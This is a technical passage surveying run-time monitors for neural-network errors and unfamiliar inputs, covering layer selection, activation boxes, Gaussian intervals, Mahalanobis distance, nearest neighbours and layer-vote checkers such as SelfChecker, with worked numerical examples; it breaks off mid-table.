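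Henzinger and colleagues tested the choice of layers on MNIST by training networks on two to nine of the ten digits, then showing them all ten. They tried every combination of the last three hidden layers and accepted an answer only if it passed the check at every watched layer. The last hidden layer alone was good enough when the network had been trained on many digits, but when it had been trained on few, combinations detected more unfamiliar digits than any single layer. Adding layers increased the number of warnings, and most of the extra warnings were correct.

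The longer tunnels in networks with few classes could explain this result, although Henzinger and colleagues did not test this. The experiment covers only the last layers of a small network, so it doesn't show whether much earlier layers would have helped.

### Earlier layers in lidar detection

The best direct evidence for reading earlier layers comes from vehicle perception. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) built a monitor for detectors that find road users in lidar data. They tested it with the PointPillars detector on KITTI, driving data recorded in Karlsruhe, and with the CenterPoint detector on nuScenes, which is larger and more varied.

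Yatbaz and colleagues labelled a frame as an error if the detector missed at least one object, meaning that no predicted box overlapped the object's true box by more than 0.7 (the shared volume divided by the combined volume). They then trained a separate image network, ResNet-18, to recognise error frames from the detector's activation maps. The maps came from the grid that the detector first builds from the laser points, a middle layer of its main network, and that network's last layer. A combined version shrank the earlier maps to the size of the last ones and used all three. For comparison, they adapted an older camera-based method that takes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of each map.

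| What the monitor reads | AUROC on KITTI | AUROC on nuScenes | GPU time per frame on KITTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial grid | 0.842 | 0.920 | 11.5 ms |
| Middle layer | 0.837 | 0.933 | 2.0 ms |
| Last layer | 0.804 | 0.892 | 1.8 ms |
| All three combined | 0.831 | 0.929 | 1.95 ms |
| Three statistics per map | 0.600 | 0.732 | not reported |

The middle layer beat the last one by 0.03 to 0.04 on both datasets and took about 0.2 ms more GPU time. The initial grid was no better overall and took nearly six times as long because of its higher resolution. Yatbaz and colleagues had expected earlier layers to help because lidar data are sparse. A distant pedestrian may return only a few points, which later, coarser maps can easily lose.

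The summary statistics did much worse than the full maps, but the input wasn't the only difference. The statistics went to a simple fully connected network, while the full maps went to ResNet-18, which can use position. Averages were probably also less useful because far fewer than 1% of the activations were nonzero.

In *TRIM*, Yatbaz and colleagues again used CenterPoint and nuScenes, with their five statistics per map taken over four successive frames. They tested every combination of an early block, a middle block and the "neck", a later stage that prepares the features for the final detection. The middle block alone had an AUROC of 0.694, compared with 0.661 for the early block and 0.637 for the neck. The early and middle blocks together reached 0.704, and adding the neck reduced this to 0.692 while requiring more computation.

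All of these scores are much lower than in the 2024 study, but the drop doesn't measure what the summaries lose, because *TRIM* counts only missed objects in a corridor ahead of the vehicle and matches them by distance instead of overlap. Yatbaz and colleagues also compared the layers on the test set, so the best score may be slightly too high. The differences between training runs were small, about 0.003 for the best combination, but they don't show how much the ranking would change with other driving scenes.

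### Recent image networks and language models

Guglielmo and Masana show how much a perfect choice of hidden layer could improve detection. They used the test results to pick the layer whose energy best separates familiar from unfamiliar images. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using this layer instead of the output's energy score raised AUROC from 0.876 to 0.903 on similar new classes and from 0.912 to 0.960 on more distant ones. This choice isn't possible at run time because it depends on the test results. When they combined the energies of all layers instead, their best method reached only 0.851 and 0.890, below the output's energy score.

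The best layer also depended on the kind of change. Later layers tended to work well for new classes, while early layers looked promising for image corruptions such as noise. For a change in brightness, the best hidden layer scored 0.830, compared with 0.565 for the output.

Hidden layers do not always work better than the output in transformers, the type of network behind language models and many recent image classifiers. In one transformer, ViT-B/16, the output scored higher than even the best hidden layer on new classes similar to the training classes for three of four training sets (0.909 against 0.794 for CIFAR-10, for example). On images less like the training data, the best hidden layer scored higher for three of the four (0.980 against 0.872 for CIFAR-100).

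In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) compared seven families of image networks, mostly transformers. They passed each hidden layer's activations through the network's final step to get a confidence score for that layer. A single middle layer rarely beat the last one. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers helped with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, but made little difference with transformers trained as ordinary classifiers.

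Meza De la Jara and colleagues also propose a way to choose layers without any unfamiliar examples. They sort each combination's scores on familiar images into a histogram and choose the combination whose histogram has the lowest entropy, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, this method reduced the share of unfamiliar images that CLIP accepted from 42% to 31%, averaged over four collections, but on one collection of scenes the share rose from 37% to 46%.

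Low entropy on familiar images is only indirect evidence that a layer separates them from unfamiliar ones, since a layer that gave every image the same score would have zero entropy but separate nothing. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026), in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*, tried the rule on medical images and found that changing the number of bins could also move AUROC by up to 19.3 percentage points. They average the entropy over several bin counts, which makes the choice steadier but not always good. For one model and a set of tissue images, their choice had an AUROC of 0.364 on unfamiliar images that resembled the familiar ones, worse than chance and the last layer's 0.527. The best single depth also varied with the type of image, with early layers best for tissue and middle layers for brain scans.

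The best layer to read also varies in language models. *Readable but Not Controllable* fits a probe at every layer to detect false answers, and the best layers in four models were 17, 14, 10 and 15. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that, in models that call external software tools, conflicts over which tool to select were easiest to detect in the middle-to-late layers. Conflicts over the names of a tool's inputs were generally easiest to detect in later layers.

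Other researchers try to avoid choosing layers by hand. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) automates the search for the best layer, and *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) trains a detector on activations from all depths. Both approaches still need examples that resemble the failures the monitor is meant to detect.

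### Choosing layers on held-out data

Engineers can limit the influence of luck by separating the data they use to choose layers from the data they use to report results. A workable procedure is:

1. Collect examples of the failures that the monitor should catch. For familiar-input errors, these are the network's own mistakes on labelled held-out data. For unfamiliar inputs, include several kinds, because corrupted copies of familiar images alone would tend to favour early layers.
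2. Split the examples into a selection set and a test set. Keep all frames from one drive, or all images from one patient, in the same set. Reserve at least one kind of unfamiliar input for the test set.
3. Start with an early, a middle and a late layer, and read the average and maximum of each map. Include the final confidence score as a competitor.
4. Build a monitor for each layer from the training data and compare them on the selection set. Use the detection rate at a tolerable false-alarm rate as well as AUROC, and fix the direction of each score at this stage.
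5. Repeat the comparison with several random splits. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* does this with five. In each, it takes the earliest layer within 0.2 percentage points of the best accuracy, and then uses the median of the five choices.
6. Add a second layer only if it improves the result by more than the variation between splits. Limit the number of combinations, since a network with twelve layers has 4,095 of them and some will do well by chance.
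7. Try full maps or a covariance matrix only on the layers that remain, and keep the more expensive version only if it clearly helps.
8. Fix every choice, then run the test set once.

If no unfamiliar examples are available, engineers can train a second network with some classes left out and use those classes as the unfamiliar examples. The layers that work best in the second network may not be the best ones in the full network, because the number of known classes affected which layers worked in the MNIST experiment.

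## Building a check from recorded activations

Once engineers have chosen which layers to watch, they can build the monitor's reference by running the training data through the trained network and recording the activations. This step requires no examples of failures, though engineers usually need held-out examples to set the alarm threshold. The main decision is how to summarise the recordings.

### The common procedure

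Most of these monitors follow the same steps:

1. Run every training input through the network and drop the ones it misclassifies.
2. Record the watched layer's activations for the remaining inputs and sort them by class.
3. Summarise the recordings for each class.
4. At run time, compare the new input's activations with the summary for the class that the network predicts.
5. Reject the answer if the mismatch exceeds a set limit.

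In Henzinger and colleagues' experiments, the monitor seemed to miss fewer unfamiliar inputs when it was built without misclassified ones. Rossolini, Biondi and Buttazzo (2021), in *Increasing the Confidence of Deep Neural Networks by Coverage Analysis*, keep only inputs that the network classifies correctly with a final confidence above 0.9. This leaves 59,309 of the 60,000 MNIST digits and 52,680 of the 60,000 clothing images in Fashion-MNIST. The stricter filter gives a tidier reference, but harder images that the network classifies correctly may then trigger more alarms. Rossolini and colleagues count false alarms only on images that pass the same confidence limit, so their figures don't show how large this effect is.

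A toy network from Henzinger and colleagues makes it easy to compare the summaries. Its watched layer has two neurons, and five training inputs of one class produce these pairs of activations:

(0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30), (0, 0.39)

Suppose the network assigns a new input to this class and the activations are (0.10, 0.33). The second value is ordinary, but the first is two and a half times the largest one recorded. Some monitors will reject this input and others will accept it.

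### On-off patterns

Cheng and colleagues' monitor records each neuron as 1 if it is on and 0 if it is off. In the example, two training inputs give the pattern 11 and three give 01. The new input also gives 11, so the monitor accepts it. But all the training inputs from the toy network's other class give 11 too, so these patterns poorly separate even the two known classes.

Accepting only recorded patterns is often too strict. A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, and the training data contain at most tens of thousands of them. Cheng and colleagues therefore also accept any pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ neurons (a Hamming distance of at most γ). With γ = 2, each recorded pattern of 40 neurons makes 820 others acceptable, 40 that differ in one neuron and 780 that differ in two. In the two-neuron example, γ = 1 would admit all four possible patterns,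 so the monitor could never raise an alarm.

Listing so many patterns would be slow, so Cheng and colleagues store them in a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions, one per neuron, in which patterns that continue in the same way share branches. Checking a pattern means following a single path, with at most one step per neuron. The diagram also makes it easy to add neighbouring patterns. Starting from 001, the program replaces each position in turn with "?", meaning either 0 or 1, which gives ?01, 0?1 and 00?. Together these cover 001 and the three patterns that differ from it in one place. Repeating the step adds the patterns that differ in two places.

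To choose γ, Cheng and colleagues increase it on labelled held-out images until an alarm is reasonably likely to mean a wrong answer. They report percentages for a monitor of the stop-sign class in a traffic-sign network. The smallest set of images that fits those percentages has 240 images, which would give these counts:

| γ | Alarms | Alarms on wrong answers | Share of alarms justified |
|---|---|---|---|
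| 0 | 79 | 8 | 10% |
| 1 | 36 | 7 | 19% |
| 2 | 17 | 7 | 41% |
| 3 | 11 | 6 | 55% |

Raising γ from 0 to 3 removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and missed only two of the eight errors that the strictest setting caught. But if the set was this small, the 55% is six errors out of eleven alarms, and one error more or less would change it by nine percentage points.

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) lets engineers replace the switching point of zero with one chosen for each neuron, such as its average activation in training. If the first neuron in the example switched at 0.05, it would be off for all five training inputs and on for the new input, so a monitor with γ = 0 would reject the new input. Cheng also divides each neuron's activations into four intervals, which takes two bits per neuron. This records more about the size of an activation, but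 it doubles the number of questions in the decision diagram, so the practical limit falls from about 200 neurons to about 100.

### Boxes

Henzinger and colleagues record the smallest and largest activation of each neuron. In the example, the first neuron ranges from 0 to 0.04 and the second from 0.27 to 0.39. Together these ranges form a box, which is a rectangle for two neurons and has more dimensions for more neurons. The new input's first activation is 0.10, above the recorded maximum of 0.04, so the input is outside the box and the monitor rejects the answer.

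A single box can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five points in two dimensions. Three points have a first coordinate between 0.1 and 0.2 and a second between 0.5 and 1.0. The other two have a first coordinate between 0.6 and 1.0 and a second between 0.2 and 0.3. One box around all five has an area of 0.72. Putting the two groups in separate boxes reduces the total area to 0.09.

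Henzinger and colleagues form such groups with k-means clustering. This method assigns each point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The number of groups must be set in advance, so they keep adding groups until the improvement in fit, measured by the squared distances to the centres, falls below a set fraction. They set this fraction to 7% for three of their four image collections. The monitor accepts an input that falls inside any box of the predicted class.

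With more groups, the boxes contain less empty space, but fewer training inputs set the bounds of each box. In the extreme case, every training input has its own box of zero size, and the monitor rejects almost everything else. To help engineers find a compromise, Wu and colleagues divide the large box into a grid and estimate what share of the cells the smaller boxes touch.

They also build boxes from inputs that the network misclassifies. Their monitor accepts an input that falls only inside boxes from correct answers, reports "uncertain" if the input falls inside both kinds of box, and rejects everything else. Frequent "uncertain" results may mean that the boxes are too large. If smaller boxes do not help, the network's right and wrong answers probably produce similar activations in that layer, so it is a poor layer for catching errors on familiar inputs.

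### What the guarantees cover

A monitor that uses boxes or on-off patterns never rejects an input that helped to build its reference, because the reference contains that input's activations. This guarantee does not cover misclassified training inputs, which the procedure leaves out, or new inputs.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that if a monitor has "converged", every warning it gives is genuine. A monitor has converged when no further input of a known class could enlarge its boxes. If it then rejects an answer, the input cannot belong to the predicted class, because the boxes would already contain the activations of any input that did. But nobody can establish convergence from a finite set of examples, since the next image may always extend a range.

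A monitor can still be far from convergence after thousands of training examples per class. Suppose a neuron's activations for one class all come from the same continuous distribution. Among n training values and one new value, each is equally likely to be the largest or the smallest, so the new value falls outside the recorded range with probability 2/(n + 1). MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, which makes the chance about 1 in 3,000 for one neuron. For a layer of 40 independent neurons with one box per digit, the chance that at least one neuron is out of range is about 1.3%.

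The traffic-sign collection averages about 900 training images per class, and the monitored layer has 84 neurons, so by the same calculation the monitor would reject about 17% of familiar inputs. Correlations between neurons usually lower the rejection rate, while clustering raises it because each box is built from fewer images. Henzinger and colleagues encountered this problem with traffic signs, where they used fewer clusters and enlarged the boxes by 10%.

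They also simulated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the reference, then running the monitor on those same images. The false alarms disappeared, as guaranteed, and the monitor often detected almost as many unfamiliar images as before. This suggests that more training data could reduce false alarms with little loss of detection, but it doesn't show that false alarms would ever stop completely in use.

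Cheng and colleagues also describe their monitor's warnings as always genuine, by which they mean that any pattern that triggers a warning is missing from the reference. This is true, and they argue that it makes the monitor easier to certify. But the network's answer may still be right, as it was for 68% of the warnings in their digit test with γ = 2.

The monitor's acceptance of an input doesn't guarantee that the output can be trusted, because an unfamiliar input can land in the empty space inside a box. Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another detection method alongside the monitor to catch such cases.

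### Making room for small differences

Some false alarms come from inputs that fall just outside a box, and enlarging the box removes them. To find how much larger the box must be to include an input, Henzinger and colleagues draw a line from the centre of the box to the input. They divide the length of this line by the distance from the centre to the edge of the box along the same line. In the example, the centre is (0.02, 0.33), the new input is 0.08 from the centre and the edge is 0.02 from it, so the box would have to be four times as large in each dimension to include the input.

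Much smaller changes can be enough for familiar inputs. For a network trained on five of the ten digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% removed all false alarms in the test. Henzinger and colleagues got this figure from the test results themselves, so an engineer would need separate data to choose how much to enlarge the boxes.

Enlarging by a percentage doesn't work for every neuron. Wu and colleagues note that the boxes around clusters often have no width in some dimensions. If a neuron is off for every training input in a cluster, its range runs from 0 to 0, and enlarging it by a percentage leaves it unchanged. Even a tiny activation would then trigger an alarm. Adding a fixed margin to every range avoids this.

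Cheng (2020) calculates the margin from the network itself. He had tried activation monitors on a laboratory race track, where small changes in lighting could cause too many false alarms. He computes how far each activation could move if every input value changed by up to Δ. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and −1, no bias, and inputs 0.5 and 0.3 has a value of 0.7. If each input can change by 0.1, the lowest possible value is 2 × 0.4 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the highest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0.

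The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and the calculation continues up to the watched layer. Each training input then contributes a range for every neuron, and the box must cover all of these ranges. In an on-off monitor, a neuron whose range crosses the switching point counts as "either". As a result, the monitor never rejects a new input that differs from a training input by at most Δ in every value. Engineers can instead apply Δ to the activations of an earlier hidden layer.

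In the race-track test, the false-alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. Cheng reports that the monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track at roughly the same rate, but he doesn't give the detection rates. Some of his other monitors had no false alarms and raised few warnings of any kind. Too few warnings are a risk because the calculation lets every neuron reach its extreme value at once. That is usually impossible, so the ranges can become much too wide after several layers.

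The guarantee can also force the monitor to accept wrong answers on manipulated inputs. In a version Cheng describes, which has a single reference for all classes, this happens if an attacker alters a training image by less than Δ and the network changes its answer. Separate references for each class would help, because the monitor would compare the altered image with the reference for the class the network wrongly predicted, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

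### Gaussian intervals

The most extreme training inputs set the edges of a box, so a single odd image can stretch a range and make the monitor accept values that are otherwise very rare. In *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues instead calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activations for each class. The monitor then treats values between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ as normal. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, about 95% of them fall in this interval.

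In the example, the first neuron has a mean of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.016, so its interval runs from −0.020 to 0.044. The new value of 0.10 is 5.5 standard deviations above the mean. The second neuron's interval runs from 0.237 to 0.399, and the new value of 0.33 is well inside it.

Requiring every neuron to be within its interval would reject most familiar inputs. With 40 independent neurons, each inside its interval for 95% of familiar inputs, all 40 would be inside for only 13%. Hashemi and colleagues therefore count the neurons in range and reject the input if there are too few. Training inputs are then no longer guaranteed to pass, because an input used to set the intervals may have many neurons outside them.

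The bell curve only approximates the activations. Hashemi and colleagues plot the activations of twelve neurons and find that the curve fits some well and others less well. ReLU activations can also pile up at zero, as three of the five do for the first neuron in the example. The Gaussian monitor still mostly matched or beat clustered boxes at similar false-alarm levels, and it was clearly better on CIFAR-10. Both monitors sometimes had low detection rates or many false alarms, which Hashemi and colleagues consider a problem for industrial use.

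*Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) adapts the intervals to object detectors. A street scene may contain cars, pedestrians and signs at once, so there is no single predicted class to compare the scene with. The monitor therefore uses one interval per neuron for all images, based on 500 street photographs. It counts the neurons outside their intervals and compares that number with the counts for 100 other familiar images. This works best when all the images have a similar setting, which is reasonable to expect from a camera that always points at roads.

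Like separate bounds, separate intervals miss correlations between neurons. Suppose half the training inputs of a class have activations near (1, 1) and the other half near (5, 5). For both neurons, the mean is 3 and the standard deviation is at least 2, so each interval covers −1 to 7. The monitor would accept (1, 5), although no training input produced activations close to that. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) address this by clustering the activations and calculating separate intervals for each cluster. At run time, the monitor finds the clusters whose centres are closest to the new input, and the neurons vote using those clusters' intervals.

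### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance takes correlations into account directly. If h is the list of activations for a new input, μ is the class mean and Σ is the covariance matrix, its square is

M² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

For two neurons this becomes

M² = (z₁² − 2rz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the numbers of standard deviations from the mean and r is the correlation between the neurons. In the example, z₁ is 5.5, z₂ is 0.29 and r is about −0.15, which gives a distance of 5.6. None of the five training inputs is more than 1.84 from the mean, so the new input stands out clearly.

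The Mahalanobis distance has a greater advantage over separate intervals when neurons are strongly correlated. With r = 0.9, an input 1.5 standard deviations above the mean on both neurons has a distance of 1.5, while an input 1.5 above on one neuron and 1.5 below on the other has a distance of 6.7. Both inputs are within the Gaussian intervals, so only the Mahalanobis distance identifies the second as very unusual.

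Lee and colleagues introduced a widely used version in 2018. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) describes it as calculating a separate mean for each class but a single covariance matrix for all classes. Sharing the matrix means that more data go into estimating it, but it also assumes that every class varies in much the same way. The score is the distance to the nearest class mean, whichever class the network predicted. If the network classifies a van as a car but the activations are close to the mean for vans, the score will look normal. Measuring the distance to the mean for cars instead could reveal the mismatch.

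Hashemi and colleagues (2024) compared Gaussian intervals with and without clusters, and tried the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10. They set each monitor to reject about 10% of correct answers on familiar images. The table shows how many wrong answers on familiar images each monitor caught.

| Monitor | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian intervals, original settings | 10.8% | 41.1% |
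| Gaussian intervals, last hidden layer | 5.2% | 21.7% |
| Gaussian intervals with three clusters, last hidden layer | 21.7% | 49.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last hidden layer | 24.2% | not reported |

Rejecting 10% of answers at random would catch about 10% of the errors. On CIFAR-10, the original Gaussian monitor was therefore barely better than chance, and the version for the last hidden layer was worse. Clustering helped considerably, but almost four in five errors still went undetected.

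The Mahalanobis distance did slightly better without clusters. It also beat the clustered intervals on five of the ten kinds of unfamiliar or altered image in the test. Adding clusters to the Mahalanobis monitor reduced its detection rate from 24.2% to 20.1% with two clusters and 16.2% with three. Hashemi and colleagues don't explain why. One possible reason is that each cluster has fewer inputs for estimating its covariance matrix.

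All three monitors of the last hidden layer read each neuron's value before ReLU, which gave better results, probably because ReLU removes all differences between negative values.

The Mahalanobis distance also works much better for some networks than for others. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) trace this to large differences in the overall size of the activations, which don't fit the assumption of a Gaussian distribution with a shared covariance matrix. They divide each list of activations by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares. The list (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). Across 44 image networks, this significantly and consistently improved detection of unfamiliar inputs. However, it discards the overall strength of the response, since (6, 8) also becomes (0.6, 0.8).

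### Nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour monitor stores the training activations themselves, so it needs no assumption about their shape. At run time, it finds the stored list closest to the new one and uses the distance as its score:

s = √[(h₁ − t₁)² + (h₂ − t₂)² + … + (h_d − t_d)²]

Here h is the new list, t is the stored one and d is the number of neurons. A common variant uses the distance to the k-th closest stored list, so that one odd training input has less influence.

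In the example, the training input closest to the new input is (0.04, 0.30), at a distance of 0.067. Training inputs are up to 0.063 from their own nearest neighbours, so the new input hardly stands out. The formula gives both neurons equal weight, although the first normally varies much less than the second. Dividing each activation by its neuron's standard deviation raises the new input's distance to 3.8, compared with at most 1.9 for the training inputs.

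Rossolini and colleagues' monitor instead finds the 75 closest training inputs for each watched layer and counts how many belong to the predicted class. It did well on several kinds of manipulated image but rejected only 35% of heavily altered digits that were far from the training data. A monitor that counted how many neurons were outside their recorded ranges rejected all of them. The neighbour count probably missed so many because every input has 75 nearest neighbours, however far away they are, and those neighbours can all belong to the predicted class. On heavily altered clothing images, the neighbour count rejected 84% and the range count again rejected all of them.

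### Running costs

The digit network was trained on 60,000 images in ten classes. At 4 bytes per number, the references for its 40-neuron layer take up the following space.

| Monitor | Numbers stored | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| One box per class | 800 | 3.2 kB |
| Gaussian intervals | 800 | 3.2 kB |
| Mahalanobis distance, shared covariance | 2,000 | 8 kB |
| Nearest neighbours | 2,400,000 | 9.6 MB |

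Boxes and Gaussian intervals take the same amount of storage however many training images there are, while the nearest-neighbour reference grows with every image. A plain nearest-neighbour search also has to compare the new input with all the stored ones. Boxes are easy to update because a new training input can only move a bound outwards.

Rossolini and colleagues measured the added running time and memory on a small network for clothing images, with monitors at three points. Counting the neurons outside their ranges made the network 22.9% slower and took about 1.3 MB. The nearest-neighbour monitor increased the running time by 1,188% and took about 3.4 GB. That monitor needed so much memory that they ran it on a different machine with different software, so the comparison isn't exact, but the difference is too large for that to matter much.

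Watching only the last of the three points reduced the nearest-neighbour monitor's extra time to 255% and its memory to 114 MB, with no loss of detection. The range count performed very poorly without the first point, so it could not save time this way.

### Boxes with a graded score

A plain box monitor gives only a yes or no, so engineers have to resize the boxes to change how often it raises an alarm. A score makes that adjustment easier. Rossolini and colleagues convert the number of neurons outside their ranges, η, into a confidence of 2^(−η/τ), where τ is the count at which confidence falls to one half. In one example with τ = 10, a genuine 8 put two neurons out of range, for a confidence of 0.87. A manipulated digit that the network misclassified as a 6 put 63 out of range, for a confidence of 0.01.

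Yahiaoui and colleagues extend this idea to clustered boxes that cover several layers. They summarise each activation map by the share of its positions with a positive value and by its smallest and largest values before ReLU. They add the activations of the last hidden layer, which gives a long list of numbers for each input. Because long lists are hard to cluster, they form the clusters using only the shares of positive positions. They then build each cluster's box from the full lists.

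Their clustering method also differs from k-means. It measures the distance between two groups by their farthest pair of points, which discourages long, thin groups and keeps the boxes tight. At run time, the monitor counts how many numbers fall outside each box of the predicted class and takes the smallest count as its score, so an input that fits any of the boxes scores 0.

Engineers can then adjust the alarm without rebuilding anything. But a count ignores how far a value is out of range. In the two-neuron example, a first activation of 0.041 would score 1, the same as one of 0.10.

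## Building a check from what each layer would have predicted

The monitors described so far compare a layer's activations with a reference for the class the network predicted. Other monitors estimate which class each watched layer would have predicted by itself, and with what confidence, then check whether these predictions agree with the network's output. If the network outputs "car" but most of the layers would have predicted "van", the monitor rejects the output. The validation layer in Scharfenberger and Karg's patent would combine such predictions. The patent does not specify how to compute each layer's confidence, but other researchers have tried small classifiers, nearest neighbours and density estimates.

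### Correct early, wrong at the end

In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) found that an image network's hidden layers often contain enough information to give the right answer even when its final answer is wrong. They attached six internal classifiers to each network, at roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its total computation. Each classifier shrinks its layer's activation maps to at most 4 by 4 and feeds them to one fully connected layer, which gives a probability for each class. Engineers can train these classifiers with the original weights frozen, so the network's own answers stay the same.

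One test used VGG-16, an image network, on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes. The final answer was right for 59% of the test images. For another 16%, it was wrong but at least one internal classifier was right, and for the remaining 25%, all seven predictions were wrong. So about 39% of the network's errors followed a correct early prediction. The highest share Kaya and colleagues found in any test was about 50%.

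A monitor could not recover all of these cases, because the count includes any image that at least one of the six classifiers got right, and a monitor cannot determine which one is right. These lost predictions also had low confidence, about 0.3 on average, compared with 0.6 for other correct internal predictions.

The clearest example is a CIFAR-10 network that Kaya and colleagues studied. It had a backdoor, a hidden rule planted to make it answer "dog" whenever a small white square appeared in the corner of an image. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was still right 87% of the time, but accuracy fell to 76% at the fifth, 38% at the sixth and 12% at the output.

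To turn such disagreement into a score, Kaya and colleagues add up the differences between the final probabilities and those of each internal classifier:

D = Σᵢ Σₖ |pₖ − qᵢₖ|

Here pₖ is the final probability of class k and qᵢₖ is the probability from internal classifier i. If the final probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and an internal classifier gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, that classifier adds 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2. Each classifier adds between 0, for perfect agreement, and 2.

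On Tiny ImageNet, an alarm set at the average disagreement score of correct answers would miss 228 of the 4,135 errors. The same rule applied to final confidence would miss 980. But the two rules may raise different numbers of false alarms, so the comparison doesn't show that disagreement ranks errors better. The internal classifiers add very little computation but can take a lot of memory. VGG-16 grew from 21.2 to 26.8 million weights, and MobileNet, a smaller network, grew from 3.4 to 11.2 million.

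### Support from neighbours and sub-models

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, measure a layer's support without training anything further. At every layer, their method finds the 75 training inputs with the most similar activations and looks up their labels. For a new input x and a candidate class j, it then counts the neighbours that belong to other classes:

α(x, j) = the number of neighbours, over all layers, whose label is not j

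With four layers there are 300 neighbours. If 240 of them are sevens, the score for "7" is 60, the number that are not sevens. The method compares this with the scores of labelled held-out images, each computed for its true class. If 150 of 750 held-out images score 60 or more, the support for "7" is 150/750, or 20%. The method repeats this for every class and picks the one with the most support, so its answer can differ from the network's. That class's support is called the credibility.

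A credibility of 20% means that a fifth of the held-out images had no more support for their true class than the new input has for the network's answer. It is not the probability that the answer is right. This definition makes it easy to choose an alarm threshold. If the held-out images are representative, rejecting answers with a credibility below 5% should reject at most about 5% of familiar inputs.

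Papernot and McDaniel showed letters to a digit classifier and found an average credibility of 6%, compared with an average softmax confidence of 33%. For a house-number classifier shown CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 15% and 52%. But credibility varies widely on familiar images, while softmax confidence on them is nearly always above 80%. The lower averages on unfamiliar images therefore don't prove that credibility separates the two groups better. Rossolini and colleagues' neighbour monitor, which uses a similar count, had trouble with inputs far from the training data.

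Dissector, a tool Wang (2020) presented in *DISSECTOR*, uses trained sub-models instead. Xiao, Beschastnikh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Self-Checking Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* that each sub-model sits on a hidden layer and produces class probabilities, of which Dissector uses the two highest. Dissector's layer weights can grow linearly, logarithmically or exponentially.

A simple support score divides the predicted class's probability by the sum of that probability and the probability of its strongest rival. If the network predicts "car" and a sub-model gives "car" 0.6 and the strongest rival, "van", 0.2, the support for "car" is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. Suppose three successive layers have supports of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their plain average is 0.53, but weights of 1, 2 and 3 raise it to 0.65 because the later layers support the answer more strongly.

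Wang reports an average area under the curve of 0.89 and an added running time of 3.3 to 5.8 milliseconds. Xiao and colleagues measured about 50 milliseconds for the same tool. They included the time the sub-models take to compute their probabilities, which is reasonable because the monitor needs these probabilities for every new image.

### How SelfChecker works

Xiao and colleagues built SelfChecker, which estimates how common the new activations are among training images of each class. The procedure has six steps:

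1. Run the training images through the network and record the activations. Average the maps in convolution layers, and drop neurons whose activations hardly vary.
2. For each class at each layer, estimate a density function, which is high where training activations are common and low where they are rare.
3. For a new image, evaluate every class's density at each layer. The class with the highest density is that layer's prediction.
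4. Use labelled validation images to find the most useful combination of layers for each class the network can predict.
5. At run time, take a majority vote over the chosen layers. If at least half of them disagree with the network, raise a provisional alarm.
6. Take a second vote to choose an alternative answer, and use it to confirm or overturn the first verdict.

The density estimate places a small bell curve on every training activation and averages the curves:

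f(x) = [K((x − x₁)/h) + … + K((x − xₘ)/h)] / (mh)

K is the standard bell curve, m is the number of training activations, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of the curves. Suppose a layer has one neuron, with training activations of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for cars and 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 for vans. With h = 0.2, a new activation of 1.6 has a density of 0.50 for cars and 0.10 for vans, so the layer predicts "car".

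The search for layers tries every combination and keeps the one with the highest F1 score on the validation images. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, so it is high only if both are high. Eight layers have 255 combinations and sixteen have 65,535. VGG-16 misclassified 113 of 10,000 MNIST test images. If it makes about as many errors on the 10,000 validation images, the search picks from 65,535 combinations based on only about eleven errors per digit.

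The second vote uses other layer combinations, which the search chooses separately for each pair of predicted class and possible true class. It also gives more weight to common confusions. For example, the network mistakes a 1 for a 7 more often than it mistakes a 2 for a 7, so when it answers 7, "1" gets a larger weight than "2" as the alternative. If the network's own answer wins this vote, SelfChecker cancels the alarm. SelfChecker can also raise an alarm that the first vote missed.

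### A vote over five layers

SelfChecker's first vote counts all the chosen layers equally. Weighting them by confidence can reverse the result, as in this made-up example, where the network has classified both images as "car".

| Watched layer | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
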